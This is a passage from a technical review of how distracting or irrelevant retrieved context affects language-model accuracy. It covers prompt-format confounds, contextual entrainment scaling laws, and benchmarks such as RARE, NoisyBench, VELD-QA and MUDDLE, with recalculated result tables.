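Compression may have contributed to the gain that compressed Llama 2 showed with noise. Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that compression did not drive the original effect, and uncompressed MPT still gained from noise. But uncompressed Llama 2 did not gain in either of two tests they ran. It fell from 60.9% to 53.6% with 14 unrelated documents in one and stayed at about 61% in the other.

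Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) had found similar failures two years earlier in *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, which also used 4-bit models and tested them on ordinary search results. Without its chat template, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 4.1% on TriviaQA with one retrieved document and 58.6% with ten, because it produced random text when given few documents. For Llama 2 7B Chat, using the template lowered the score on Natural Questions. With five documents and a 15-token limit, the model scored 19.2% without the template and 0.5% with it, because the template made its answers too wordy. This makes it more likely that answer format caused the near-zero Llama 2 baseline in Ding and colleagues' experiment, which used the same retriever.

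Unrelated text may still help in some conditions. In *More Documents, Same Length* (2025), larger models improved as the number of random Wikipedia paragraphs in the prompt increased. But the models in that study did significantly better with only the supporting documents than in the main experiment, where the prompts also contained distractors. So the larger models may have done no better with many random paragraphs than they would have with none.

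### Comparing generations again

Mazuryk and colleagues ran the original and revised settings on five models. They also tried an alternative instruction, which asked for a short answer based on the context and told the model to say so if it was unsure. They ran this instruction with the chat template and the 100-token limit too. In the next table, "change" is the effect, in points, of adding 14 unrelated documents.

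| | Original: golden only | Change | Revised: golden only | Change | Alternative: golden only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9 | +0.1 | 81.3 | −2.4 | 77.3 | −5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6 | +53.3 | 87.0 | −2.0 | 80.2 | −0.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 | −3.5 | 85.7 | −1.3 | 82.5 | −0.6 |
| Falcon3 7B | 71.3 | −2.6 | 85.7 | −2.6 | 78.6 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6 | −7.3 | 87.1 | −0.2 | 76.1 | +2.2 |

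In the original setting, Llama 2 scores 46 points higher than Llama 3 and slightly higher than Qwen2.5, which loses more to noise than any other model. With the revised instruction, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 both lead Llama 2 by about 6 points, and noise hardly affects Qwen2.5. A researcher who saw only the first pair of columns could conclude that newer models were becoming less robust.

The generation effect also varies between the two more sensible prompts. Llama 2 loses 0.4 points more than Llama 3 with the revised instruction, and 4.5 points more with the alternative. Llama 2's replies may express uncertainty more often when the prompt is long. Some of its 5-point loss would then come from those replies rather than from wrong answers. Counting them would show whether this is the case.

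The scoring may also hide some harm from noise. With 100 tokens available, a model can copy a sentence from the golden document and pass the containment test without picking out the answer. So although the losses in the revised setting are small, the model might not choose the right name if it had to give only one.

Giving every model the same prompt doesn't make the comparison fair, either. In *Time to Revist Exact Match* (2025), switching to a prompt with a chat template on questions about tables raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 44.5% to 99.6% for Qwen2.5 7B but lowered it from 82.0% to 74.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. A template can also be wrong without anyone noticing. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) found a faulty template bundled with a downloaded copy of a model. The fault lowered scores by about 5 points overall and by 8 to 10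 on questions that needed two steps. Those losses are as large as many of the differences between model generations.

### When learning the format looks like robustness

To see how much the baseline matters, suppose that fine-tuning brought both Llama 2 and Llama 3 to 90% with the golden document alone. The gain would then depend on which of Mazuryk and colleagues' settings supplied the baseline:

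| Setting used for the released models | Gain for Llama 2 | Gain for Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.1 | 75.4 |
| Chat template | 80.9 | 22.5 |
| Longer limit | 35.3 | 12.3 |
| Revised instruction | 8.7 | 3.0 |

The models and the final score are the same in every row. But the newer model seems to benefit from fine-tuning far more than the older one in the first row, far less in the second, and about 6 points less in the last. None of these gains involves noise, because the prompt contains only a golden document.

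Results from a real robust-training method show the same problem. In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to answer from a mix of golden documents and distractors, with written reasoning that quotes the useful passage. One test, Torch Hub, asks for the line of code that loads a suitable machine-learning model. With retrieved documents, the released model scored 8.6 and the RAFT version scored 84.95. Zhang and colleagues present this 76-point gain as evidence of better reading and robustness to distractors. But a version fine-tuned and tested without documents scored 84.94, so learning to ignore distractors added nothing measurable on this test.

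The result was different on HotpotQA, where the released model scored 0.03 with retrieved documents. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its answers not matching the style of the reference answers. After fine-tuning without documents, the model still scored only 4.4 when tested with them, while RAFT reached 35.3, so style alone can't account for the whole gain. Robustness can't either, because RAFT without the written reasoning scored 25.6.

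A generation effect can also arise without retrieved text. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning every model on the same task data reduced the lead to half a point on each. The older models gained much more from this, probably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar tasks.

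Answer format mattered there too. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear lead when scoring was based on which answer a model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. They had a large lead when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice.

The older model's larger gains in Ding and colleagues' results could thus be partly because the newer model had more practice at answering questions in the required form. That practice can't explain the whole difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3, because Llama 3 stayed clearly ahead after every kind of fine-tuning except V-REx.

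Studies of reasoning have had the same problem with baselines. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that many reported training gains did not hold up well against carefully tuned baselines. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), fixing just the first two tokens of the reply could bring an untuned model's score close to that of the same model after reinforcement learning. Part of a large training gain may therefore come from abilities that a better prompt would have brought out.

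### How far this affects the reported decline

Formatting problems mainly cast doubt on the claim that the gain from fine-tuning falls as models improve. They matter much less for the extra gain from specialised training, because both versions being compared could learn the format during training. The disappearance of V-REx's advantage between Llama 2 and Llama 3 therefore needs another explanation.

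Mazuryk and colleagues' results also do not refute the decline in the gain from fine-tuning. They did not fine-tune any models, and they tested models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters on only Natural Questions. Every prompt in their comparison of generations contained a golden document, and the added passages were unrelated to the question, so the results provide little evidence about hard distractors or failed searches. The gain also declined slightly in Ding and colleagues' Qwen pair, whose baselines are much more believable than Llama 2's.

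To find out how much of such a fall has to do with noise, an experimenter could first choose the best prompt for each released model on a separate set of questions. A version fine-tuned only on questions and short answers, like the one Yoran and colleagues trained without passages, would then show how much of the gain comes from learning the format.

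## Do larger models ignore noise better without training for it?

Three other studies measured how much noise lowers a released model's performance, which Ding and colleagues did not do. Larger models usually did better, but with clear exceptions. In one study, they handled one kind of noise better than smaller models and another kind worse.

### When retrieval makes an answer worse

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, asked whether retrieval always beats answering from memory, whether more documents always help, and whether their order matters. Each question has its own metric:

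- No degradation: how often the answer with retrieved documents is at least as good as the model's answer to the same question without them.
- Stability as documents are added: how often the answer with more documents is at least as good as the answer with fewer.
- Stability under reordering: how little the score changes when the same documents appear in a different order.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly from memory and with 5 retrieved documents, incorrectly with 10, and correctly again with 20. Retrieval did no harm in two of the three cases, and adding documents did no harm in one of the two increases, from 10 to 20. If the model answers correctly with the same 10 documents in reverse order, it also loses marks because its answer depends on their order.

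All three metrics measure change, so a model that is wrong every time gets a perfect score. A model that knows more also has more to lose. If answers are simply right or wrong, the no-degradation rate is

1 − K × S,

where K is the share of questions that the model can answer from memory and S is the share of those answers that retrieval spoils. Take a small model that knows 20% of the answers and a large one that knows 50%, and let retrieval spoil a fifth of the known answers in each. The small model scores 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% and the large one 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 90%, although noise is equally likely to mislead them. To match the small model, the large one would have to lose only 8% of its known answers.

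The revised version of the study covers 1,891 questions and 11 models. The models include Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, Llama with 8 and 70 billion, and members of the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. All 11 scored above 75%, which is fairly high, but even a no-degradation rate of 90% would mean that retrieval made the answer worse in one case in ten.

Larger models did not always score higher. On MS MARCO, a set of questions people typed into Bing, GPT-5-mini beat the full GPT-5. This may be partly because GPT-5 can answer more of the questions correctly without retrieved text, so noise can turn more of its correct answers into wrong ones.

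Cao and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. Performance fell most for the Qwen and GPT models, even on questions that need only one fact. Reasoning must therefore do more than combine facts from several passages, and it may help a model decide which passage to rely on. None of the four models in Ding and colleagues' generation comparison had this kind of reasoning mode. If newer models seem more robust, some of the improvement may come from reasoning rather than from their size.

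The best number of documents to retrieve also depends on the model. *RAGGED* (Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) found that some models improve as the number of documents rises, while others get worse because the extra text distracts them. Changing the retriever, reranker or prompt affected the scores but did not fundamentally alter these patterns. So differences in robustness between models can persist when the prompt changes, even though Mazuryk and colleagues reversed the apparent effect of noise by changing the prompt format.

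### Credit for refusing to answer

When a passage doesn't contain the answer, it can be better for the model to say so than to guess. *RARE* counts such refusals as successes. Its questions come from 527 documents: company filings, OECD economic surveys and reports on US housing programmes. Models are less likely to have memorised these than the Wikipedia facts in most RAG tests.

The experiments used 6,000 questions. A model might receive the golden document, the same document reworded by translating it into another language and back, or a version with the answer deleted, which turns it into a hard distractor. It might also receive ordinary search results. The researchers varied the questions too, with typos, rewording and irrelevant additions. These are the responses that count as robust:

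| Documents in the prompt | Model knows the answer without documents | Model doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Golden, original or reworded | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| Golden with the answer deleted | Correct answer or refusal | Refusal |
| Ordinary search results | Correct answer or refusal | Correct answer or refusal |

These rules heavily reward refusing to answer. A model that refused every question would get full marks in the last two rows, even if the search results contained the answer. The document score below averages over reworded documents, documents with the answer deleted, and search results. If these count equally, that model would score 0.67, about the same as GPT-4.1.

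| | Overall | Document score | Search results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.318 | 0.254 | 0.389 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.607 | 0.587 | 0.649 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.627 | 0.630 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.820 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.665 | 0.700 | 0.611 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.664 | 0.701 | 0.598 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.589 | 0.651 | 0.531 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.646 | 0.651 | 0.613 |
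| GPT-4.1 | 0.675 | 0.668 | 0.654 |

In the Llama family, the overall score rises with each increase in model size, and the 90B model's score is the highest of any model tested. In the Qwen3 family, the 32B model does no better than the 4B model. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but the larger GPT-4.1 models have higher overall scores, though their scores on documents differ little.

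Results are also mixed in another version of the paper, which tests a partly different set of models. Llama 3.1 scored 0.427 at 8B and 0.542 at 70B, but Qwen3 scored 0.566 at 14B and 0.557 at 32B. The Qwen3 difference is too small to mean much by itself, though the 32B model scored below a smaller one in both versions. The two smaller GPT-4.1 models switched order between versions, with mini below nano in this one and above it in the table.

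According to the paper, size has a weak effect on the document score because larger models tend to make up an answer when they don't know it and the document doesn't contain it, while some smaller models decline to answer. That could explain the Qwen3 result, but it doesn't fit the Llama family, whose document score tripled between 1B and 90B. How readily a model declines to answer probably depends on how its developer trained it as well as on its size.

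The Qwen3 models also ran with their reasoning mode off, although every model was prompted to think step by step. Cao and colleagues found that Qwen was among the models whose performance dropped most without reasoning, so the 32B model might do better with reasoning mode on.

Questions that needed facts from several passages were harder than single-fact questions in all three subject areas, and the gap was widest for the smaller models. A developer who tests a small model only on single-fact questions could therefore overestimate how well it will perform on more complicated searches.

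### Words that appeared in the prompt

Part of the harm from noise may come from models' tendency to copy from the prompt. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that a language model gives a token a higher score if it has already appeared in the prompt, even if it is a random word. They call this contextual entrainment.

The score is a logit, the number that a model assigns to each possible next token before converting the numbers into probabilities. Entrainment is the change in a token's logit when some context is added:

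Δ = logit(token | context) − logit(token | no context).

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how this shift changes with model size. They used simple factual prompts such as "The capital of Germany is", where the right answer is Berlin, and put one of four kinds of context in front:

| Kind of context | Example | Distracting word |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The capital of Germany is Munich. | Munich |
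| Related statement | The capital of France is Paris. | Paris |
| Irrelevant statement | Dolphins are mammals. | mammals |
| Random word | Telescope. | Telescope |

The first is a one-sentence counterfactual passage, the second is a one-sentence hard distractor, and the third corresponds to an unrelated document. The fourth is closest to the strings of random words that Cuconasu and colleagues added to their prompts.

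In the largest model tested, the average logit of a random word was −2.27 without context and −0.30 when the word came before the question, so Δ = 1.97. This increase multiplies the word's odds by e^1.97, or about 7, relative to any word whose logit has not changed.

#### The scaling laws

For each kind of context, Kukreja and colleagues fitted a power law,

E(N) = aN^b,

where E is the shift for the distracting word, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants. If b is negative, larger models are less affected. Doubling the size multiplies the shift by 2^b, which is about 0.80 for b = −0.33 and 1.16 for b = 0.22.

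The main results come from Cerebras-GPT, a family of seven models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest has 117 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the law predicts that the shift will change by a factor of 117^b between them. For false statements, this factor is 117^−0.33 = 0.21. Multiplying the smallest model's measured shift of 9.69 by 0.21 gives a predicted shift of about 2.0 for the largest. The next table shows the same calculation for each kind of context.

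| | b | Measured at 111M | Predicted at 13B | Measured at 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | −0.330 | 9.69 | 2.01 | 2.30 |
| Related statement | −0.135 | 7.06 | 3.71 | 3.90 |
| Irrelevant statement | +0.091 | 3.02 | 4.66 | 4.61 |
| Random word | +0.217 | 0.82 | 2.31 | 1.97 |

The shift for false statements fell to about a quarter of its original value, slightly less than predicted. For random words it more than doubled, though the law predicted it would nearly triple. None of the four 95% confidence intervals for b includes zero. A second model family, Pythia, shows the same split, with exponents of −0.26 for false statements, −0.09 for related ones, +0.08 for irrelevant ones and +0.16 for random words.

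Extending these laws to much larger models would be risky. In Cerebras-GPT, most of the change occurred below 3 billion parameters. The shift for false statements was 2.46 at 2.7B, 2.77 at 6.7B and 2.30 at 13B, and the shift for random words rose only from 1.76 to 1.97 over the same range. In Pythia, by contrast, the shift for false statements kept falling, from 2.93 at 2.8B to 2.06 at 12B.

The fall in Δ for false statements also has two parts. After reading the false statement, the 13B Cerebras model gave the wrong answer a logit of 8.49, compared with 13.35 for the smallest model. But it also gave the wrong answer a higher logit before reading anything, 6.19 compared with 3.65, which accounts for about a third of the fall. Kukreja and colleagues write that the distracting words' starting logits show no consistent trend with size, but the starting logits they report for false statements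 rise fairly steadily up to 6.7B.

They suggest that larger models are better both at picking up patterns from the prompt, including words to copy, and at rejecting text that conflicts with what they learned in training. A false statement about Germany's capital triggers both abilities, but the rejection is stronger. The word "Telescope" contradicts nothing, so larger models are just more likely to copy it. This is plausible, but the experiment measured only outputs and did not check whether separate parts of the model do the copying and the rejecting.

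#### A larger shift does not mean more errors

Entrainment measures how far a distracting word's logit moves, not whether it overtakes the right answer's. The next table gives the right answer's average lead over the distracting word, in logits. A negative number means that the distracting word has the higher logit on average.

| | 111M: no context | 111M: with context | 13B: no context | 13B: with context |
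|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 0.97 | −5.53 | 2.10 | 1.03 |
| Related statement | 1.62 | −4.09 | 4.93 | 4.37 |
| Irrelevant statement | 6.30 | 3.33 | 10.40 | 5.96 |
| Random word | 6.27 | 5.54 | 10.42 | 8.24 |

A random word cut the right answer's lead by more in the largest model (2.18) than in the smallest (0.73), but the largest model's lead was still bigger afterwards, at 8.24 compared with 5.54. These leads mean the right answer was about 250 times as likely as the random word in the smallest model and about 3,800 times as likely in the largest.

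With context added, the largest model's lead is bigger than the smallest model's for every kind of noise. The difference matters most for false and related statements, where on average the smallest model prefers the wrong answer and the largest prefers the right one. The paper's warning that larger models are more susceptible to arbitrary noise is therefore true of the shift, but these averages don't suggest that larger models would make more mistakes. The small losses that Mazuryk and colleagues found with a suitable prompt are consistent with this.

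Resisting the prompt isn't always desirable either. A model that rejects "The capital of Germany is Munich" because it learned in training that the capital is Berlin may also reject a true report that a company has a new chief executive, the kind of fact RAG is meant to supply. A small shift for false statements could therefore come from an ability to recognize falsehoods or from a general tendency to reject what documents say. Telling these apart would also require testing true statements that contradict what the model learned in training.

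#### Newer models

Cerebras-GPT and Pythia are base models from 2023, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The experiment put only a word or a sentence before the question, which is very different from giving a current chat model five long passages and an instruction to use them.

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea from single tokens to whole sentences and compares 20 newer models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Entrainment decreased as models grew, but only slightly in Qwen3, from 3.91 at 0.6B to 3.35 at 32B. If that change followed a power law, b would be about −0.04, much closer to zero than any of the Cerebras-GPT exponents, though the two studies measure different things. A separate measure, called distraction, rose with size, from 0.6 or less in the smallest models to between 0.8 and 1.0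 in the largest, so even among newer models the effect of size depends on the measure used.

In the same paper, masking a shared set of attention heads roughly halved entrainment, on average, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and preserved the models' performance. Ding and colleagues' heat map lacked this kind of intervention. The result also suggests that robust training may not be the only way to make a model copy less from its prompt.

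### Size, noise and the need for training

A developer can't predict a model's robustness from its size without knowing what kind of noise it will face. In Kukreja and colleagues' experiments, larger models were less swayed by false and related statements but more by irrelevant ones. In *RARE*, where models often had to recognise that the answer was missing, size helped Llama much more than Qwen3.

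None of the three main studies fine-tuned a model to resist noise, so none measured a gain from training. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the largest Vicuna model started out the most robust but still needed noisy examples to stay that way. Training against false statements might help a large model less, because it already resists them better, while training against irrelevant text might not lose value in the same way, but these guesses need testing.

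## Reasoning models with distracting context

Written reasoning could help a model identify a useless passage, but it could also carry a mistake from that passage into the answer. Lee and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b on NoisyBench, a benchmark for reasoning models that they released in January 2026. Several tests of newer models have found smaller losses than NoisyBench did, though this is partly because the tests differ.

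### How NoisyBench works

The benchmark adds noise to eleven existing datasets. Three of them (SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique) involve retrieved documents, and three test reasoning in mathematics, science and logic. Another three test self-awareness, survival instinct and social bias, and the last two test tool use in customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline.

Each of the 2,766 questions appears in four conditions: without distractors, with random documents, with an unrelated chat history and with a hard distractor. Lee and colleagues checked that the random documents contained nothing relevant. The distractors come before the question, and most are longer than 12,000 tokens.

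For the retrieval tasks, the hard distractors came with the original datasets. For the reasoning and alignment tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote long passages that looked relevant but left the correct answer unchanged. It then checked its own passages for consistency and leaked answers, which removed 2.7% of the questions. It also rechecked answers that an automatic checker had marked wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of the seven models tested, so these roles could have helped or hurt its score.

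Most of the scores are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. With n samples, c of them correct,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Lee and colleagues set k to 8 where the original benchmark had no value of its own. If a model gives eight answers and k is 8, one correct answer earns full marks. Noise could then reduce the number of correct answers from eight to one without changing the score. The two tool-use tasks have the opposite rule and require all k attempts to succeed.

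### The effect of the harmonic mean

Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 77.8 to 48.0 with hard distractors is a loss of 38.3%, slightly more than the 35.4% lost by the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. With random documents, Pro's average was 70.8. These averages are harmonic means. For eleven scores x₁ to x₁₁,

H = 11 / (1/x₁ + … + 1/x₁₁),

so a score close to zero can outweigh all the others.

This happened to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1. Its published average fell by 80.6%, from 32.4 to 6.3, the largest drop in the study. With hard distractors it scored 0.8 on the shop tasks, and that one score makes up 72% of the sum in the formula. A score of 1.6 would have made its average 9.8.

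The next table recalculates the losses to hard distractors using ordinary means.

| | No distractors | Hard distractors | Loss, ordinary mean | Loss, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 57.0 | 28.9% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 54.2 | 26.1% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.8 | 57.1 | 24.7% | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 59.8 | 20.6% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 63.5 | 40.5 | 36.3% | 40.5% |
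| Qwen3 4B | 62.7 | 40.3 | 35.8% | 43.9% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 48.5 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 80.6% |

Using the ordinary mean cuts the distilled model's loss almost in half. By this measure, the four stronger models lose 21% to 29% of their scores and the three weaker ones lose 36% to 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro still loses the largest share among the stronger models, so the choice of average does not explain why it did worse than Flash.

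The two groups differ mainly in their starting scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 23 points and the distilled model lost 22, but the distilled model started from a much lower score.

### The retrieval tasks

For RAG, the three retrieval datasets matter most. These are their ordinary means:

| | No distractors | Random documents | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0 | 77.0 | 44.8 |
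| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.5 | 68.3 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.1 | 53.7 | 57.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.1 | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 64.8 | 58.1 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.2 | 58.4 | 25.6 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 56.3 | 49.4 | 18.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 2 points when given random documents but 34 when given hard distractors. A developer who tested it only with random text would have thought it almost immune to noise.

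The comparison between models is less reliable. On MultihopRAG with hard distractors, five models scored between 26 and 33, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.3 and gpt-oss-120b 72.4. The gap could reflect a real difference in robustness, but the untrained Qwen3 30B scored 28.0 on this test in the main results and 61.0 in the paper's training experiment, so something in the set-up probably changed between runs. Lee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b through a different service from the other five models.

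Which model distractors hurt more also varies by dataset. On SealQA, hard distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.6 points and gpt-oss-120b's by 22.8. On Musique, Gemini lost 49.9 points and gpt-oss-120b lost 20.7.

### Model size

Lee and colleagues also tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Robustness generally improved with size, most clearly between 4B and 8B. It improved little beyond 8B, and the 14B and 32B models had nearly identical results. The pattern was similar for all three kinds of noise.

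This is consistent with *RARE*, where Qwen3 32B did no better than Qwen3 4B. The Qwen3 30B in the tables above is not a good test of size because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Hard distractors hurt its performance about as much as they hurt the 4B model's.

### Longer reasoning

Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on some datasets and less accurate on others. With hard distractors, the longer answers were less accurate on every dataset and model in this analysis.

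A model may write more when its context is noisy because it has already become confused. In that case, cutting the reasoning short would not make the answer right. Comparing answers to the same question rules out another explanation, that hard questions lead to both long reasoning and errors, but it does not show that a model should think less when its context is noisy.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models trivial questions with distracting context. For example, a prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities and asks how many fruits there are. In one version, the models chose how long to reason. In the other, the prompt set a reasoning budget, which bears on whether reasoning length itself affects the answers.

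Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned for longer. This happened both when it was given a reasoning budget and when it chose the length itself, so longer reasoning seems to have caused some of the drop. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning got longer, but only when it chose the length itself. For that model, confusion may have caused the longer reasoning. OpenAI's o3 had more stable accuracy, and it improved with a larger budget when the distractor was Python code.

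These results from July 2025 don't contradict Cao and colleagues' finding that models did worse with reasoning turned off, because a little reasoning can help even if a lot of it doesn't. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found this pattern in *The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026) when they put nonsense words in front of exam questions. Going from no reasoning to a low setting made GPT-5.4's answers much more stable, but going from medium to high did not reduce its worst losses further.

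In NoisyBench, the models wrote more and made more mistakes as distractors became more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not lead to longer answers, so the extra reasoning seems to come from checking material that looks relevant.

### Training against distractors

Lee and colleagues trained three of the seven models on a new dataset, NoisyInstruct, whose examples combine questions with distractors, helpful hints, both or neither. They compared three methods:

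- Supervised fine-tuning: the model learns to reproduce a reference answer and the useful passage.
- Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward: the model writes several answers, and training favours those that a second language model judges correct.
- The same with a rationale-aware reward: the model also earns a reward for copying or paraphrasing the useful information in a marked part of its reasoning. (Lee and colleagues abbreviate this as RARE, but it has no connection with the benchmark of that name.)

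The added reward is meant to distinguish an answer based on the right passage from a lucky one. Suppose a model writes three answers. The first uses the right passage and is correct, the second quotes a distractor but is correct from memory, and the third is wrong. The outcome rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, here 2/3, so it reinforces the first two answers equally. If the passage reward has the same weight as the outcome reward, the totals become 2, 1 and 0, and only the first answer is above the average of 1.

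With hard distractors, Qwen3 4B's published average was 24.6 before training. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 16.7, training with the outcome reward raised it to 31.5, and training with both rewards raised it to 33.4. The next table gives ordinary means for all three models, also with hard distractors.

| | Qwen3 4B | R1-Distill 8B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 34.4 | 26.8 | 50.3 |
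| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.2 | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Outcome reward | 40.8 | 39.7 | 50.8 |
| Outcome and rationale-aware rewards | 42.9 | 42.4 | 52.7 |
| *Gain from using both rewards* | 8.5 | 15.7 | 2.4 |
| *Extra gain from the rationale-aware reward* | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

The model with the highest starting score gained the least from training, but the special reward added about 2 points to each of the three models. That model's total gain was therefore smaller mostly because the ordinary outcome reward added less.

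Three models from two families are too few to establish a trend, and the pattern is different on the retrieval tasks alone. On those tasks, the total gains were 3.2 points for Qwen3 4B, 14.3 for the distilled model and 4.9 for Qwen3 30B, so the larger Qwen model gained slightly more than the smaller one. The rationale-aware reward raised the Qwen models' scores by 2.3 and 1.9 points but lowered the distilled model's by 3.4.

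#### Problems with the training results

Qwen3 4B's starting score is also in doubt. According to the paper, the training experiment and the main test used the same version of the model, yet its published average with hard distractors was 24.6 in the training experiment and 32.7 in the main test. On the mathematics questions, it scored 14.4 in the training experiment and 59.3 in the main test. The trained model's average of 33.4 is therefore only 0.7 points higher than the untrained model's average in the main test. Some of the gain may have come from correcting whatever lowered the starting score.

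One published average is wrong. With random documents, the paper reports that training Qwen3 4B with both rewards raised its average from 35.7 to 55.5, but the eleven scores in that row have a harmonic mean of 44.6 and an ordinary mean of 51.0. Using the harmonic mean, the gain is about 9 points instead of 20. That is still larger than the gain from the outcome reward alone, which raised the average to 38.1.

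Training with the rationale-aware reward also raised scores on prompts without distractors, so part of the gain on prompts with distractors came from general improvement rather than resistance to noise.

#### Why supervised fine-tuning failed here

Supervised fine-tuning lowered both Qwen models' averages under every kind of noise, whereas simple fine-tuning helped in the earlier experiments. The difference may be due to the tasks. The earlier experiments trained and tested models on similar short factual questions, while NoisyInstruct covers mathematics, code, science and conversation, and the tests range from competition problems to airline bookings. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. Qwen3 30B's mathematics score fell from 55.3 to 30.6 with hard distractors, which is consistent with that explanation.

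The experiment doesn't show that noisy examples caused the damage, because it didn't include a version fine-tuned on the same questions without distractors. The training examples were also at most 8,192 tokens long, shorter than most of the distractors in the test.

Fine-tuning did help the distilled model with hard distractors. With random documents, its published average fell from 11.6 to 8.9, but this is another effect of the harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight. The model's score on the shop tasks dropped from 1.7 to 1.1, while its ordinary mean rose from 36.2 to 41.3.

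Supervised training on examples with noise can also work at a larger scale. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a November report on an 80-billion-parameter base model, irrelevant documents cut the model's factual scores by 30% to 40% before such training and by 10% afterwards.

### Tests of newer models

The models in NoisyBench are now at least a generation old. In October 2026, Sourati, Liu and colleagues tested several newer models in *VELD-QA*, using questions about long PDF documents that the models read as page images. In one setting, the models received only the pages that contained the evidence, and in another they received the whole document, in which the evidence usually took up less than 2% of the pages. A language model graded the answers and gave half marks for partly correct ones.

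| | Evidence pages only | Whole document | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7 | 79.1 | −2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2 | 78.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2 | 75.4 | −4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0 | 72.0 | −4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 56.0 | −18.0 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 73.9 | 53.2 | −20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 46.1 | −24.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 64.6 | 56.6 | −8.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.1 | 28.2 | −10.9 |

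The strongest models lost the fewest points when given the whole document instead of the evidence pages alone, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost fewer than Flash, the reverse of the NoisyBench result. But a good score on the evidence pages did not guarantee a small loss. GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Muse Glimmer scored within about 2 points of each other on those pages, but lost 4, 18 and 21 points with the whole document. GPT-6 Astra also lost slightly more than its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

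Some of these losses may not be due to distraction, because the models read documents of more than eight pages in batches and could have made errors when combining their findings. However, a third of the dataset's questions are about single-page documents, which have no extra pages to distract the models, so the losses on longer documents must be larger than the averages.

*MUDDLE*, from August 2026, gives each model the right document as text, with two or four others. The random documents match the hard distractors in length. The table shows how adding four documents changed the percentage of correct answers.

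| | Right document only | Four random documents added | Four hard distractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | −1.5 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | −2.2 | −0.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | −3.7 | −6.2 |

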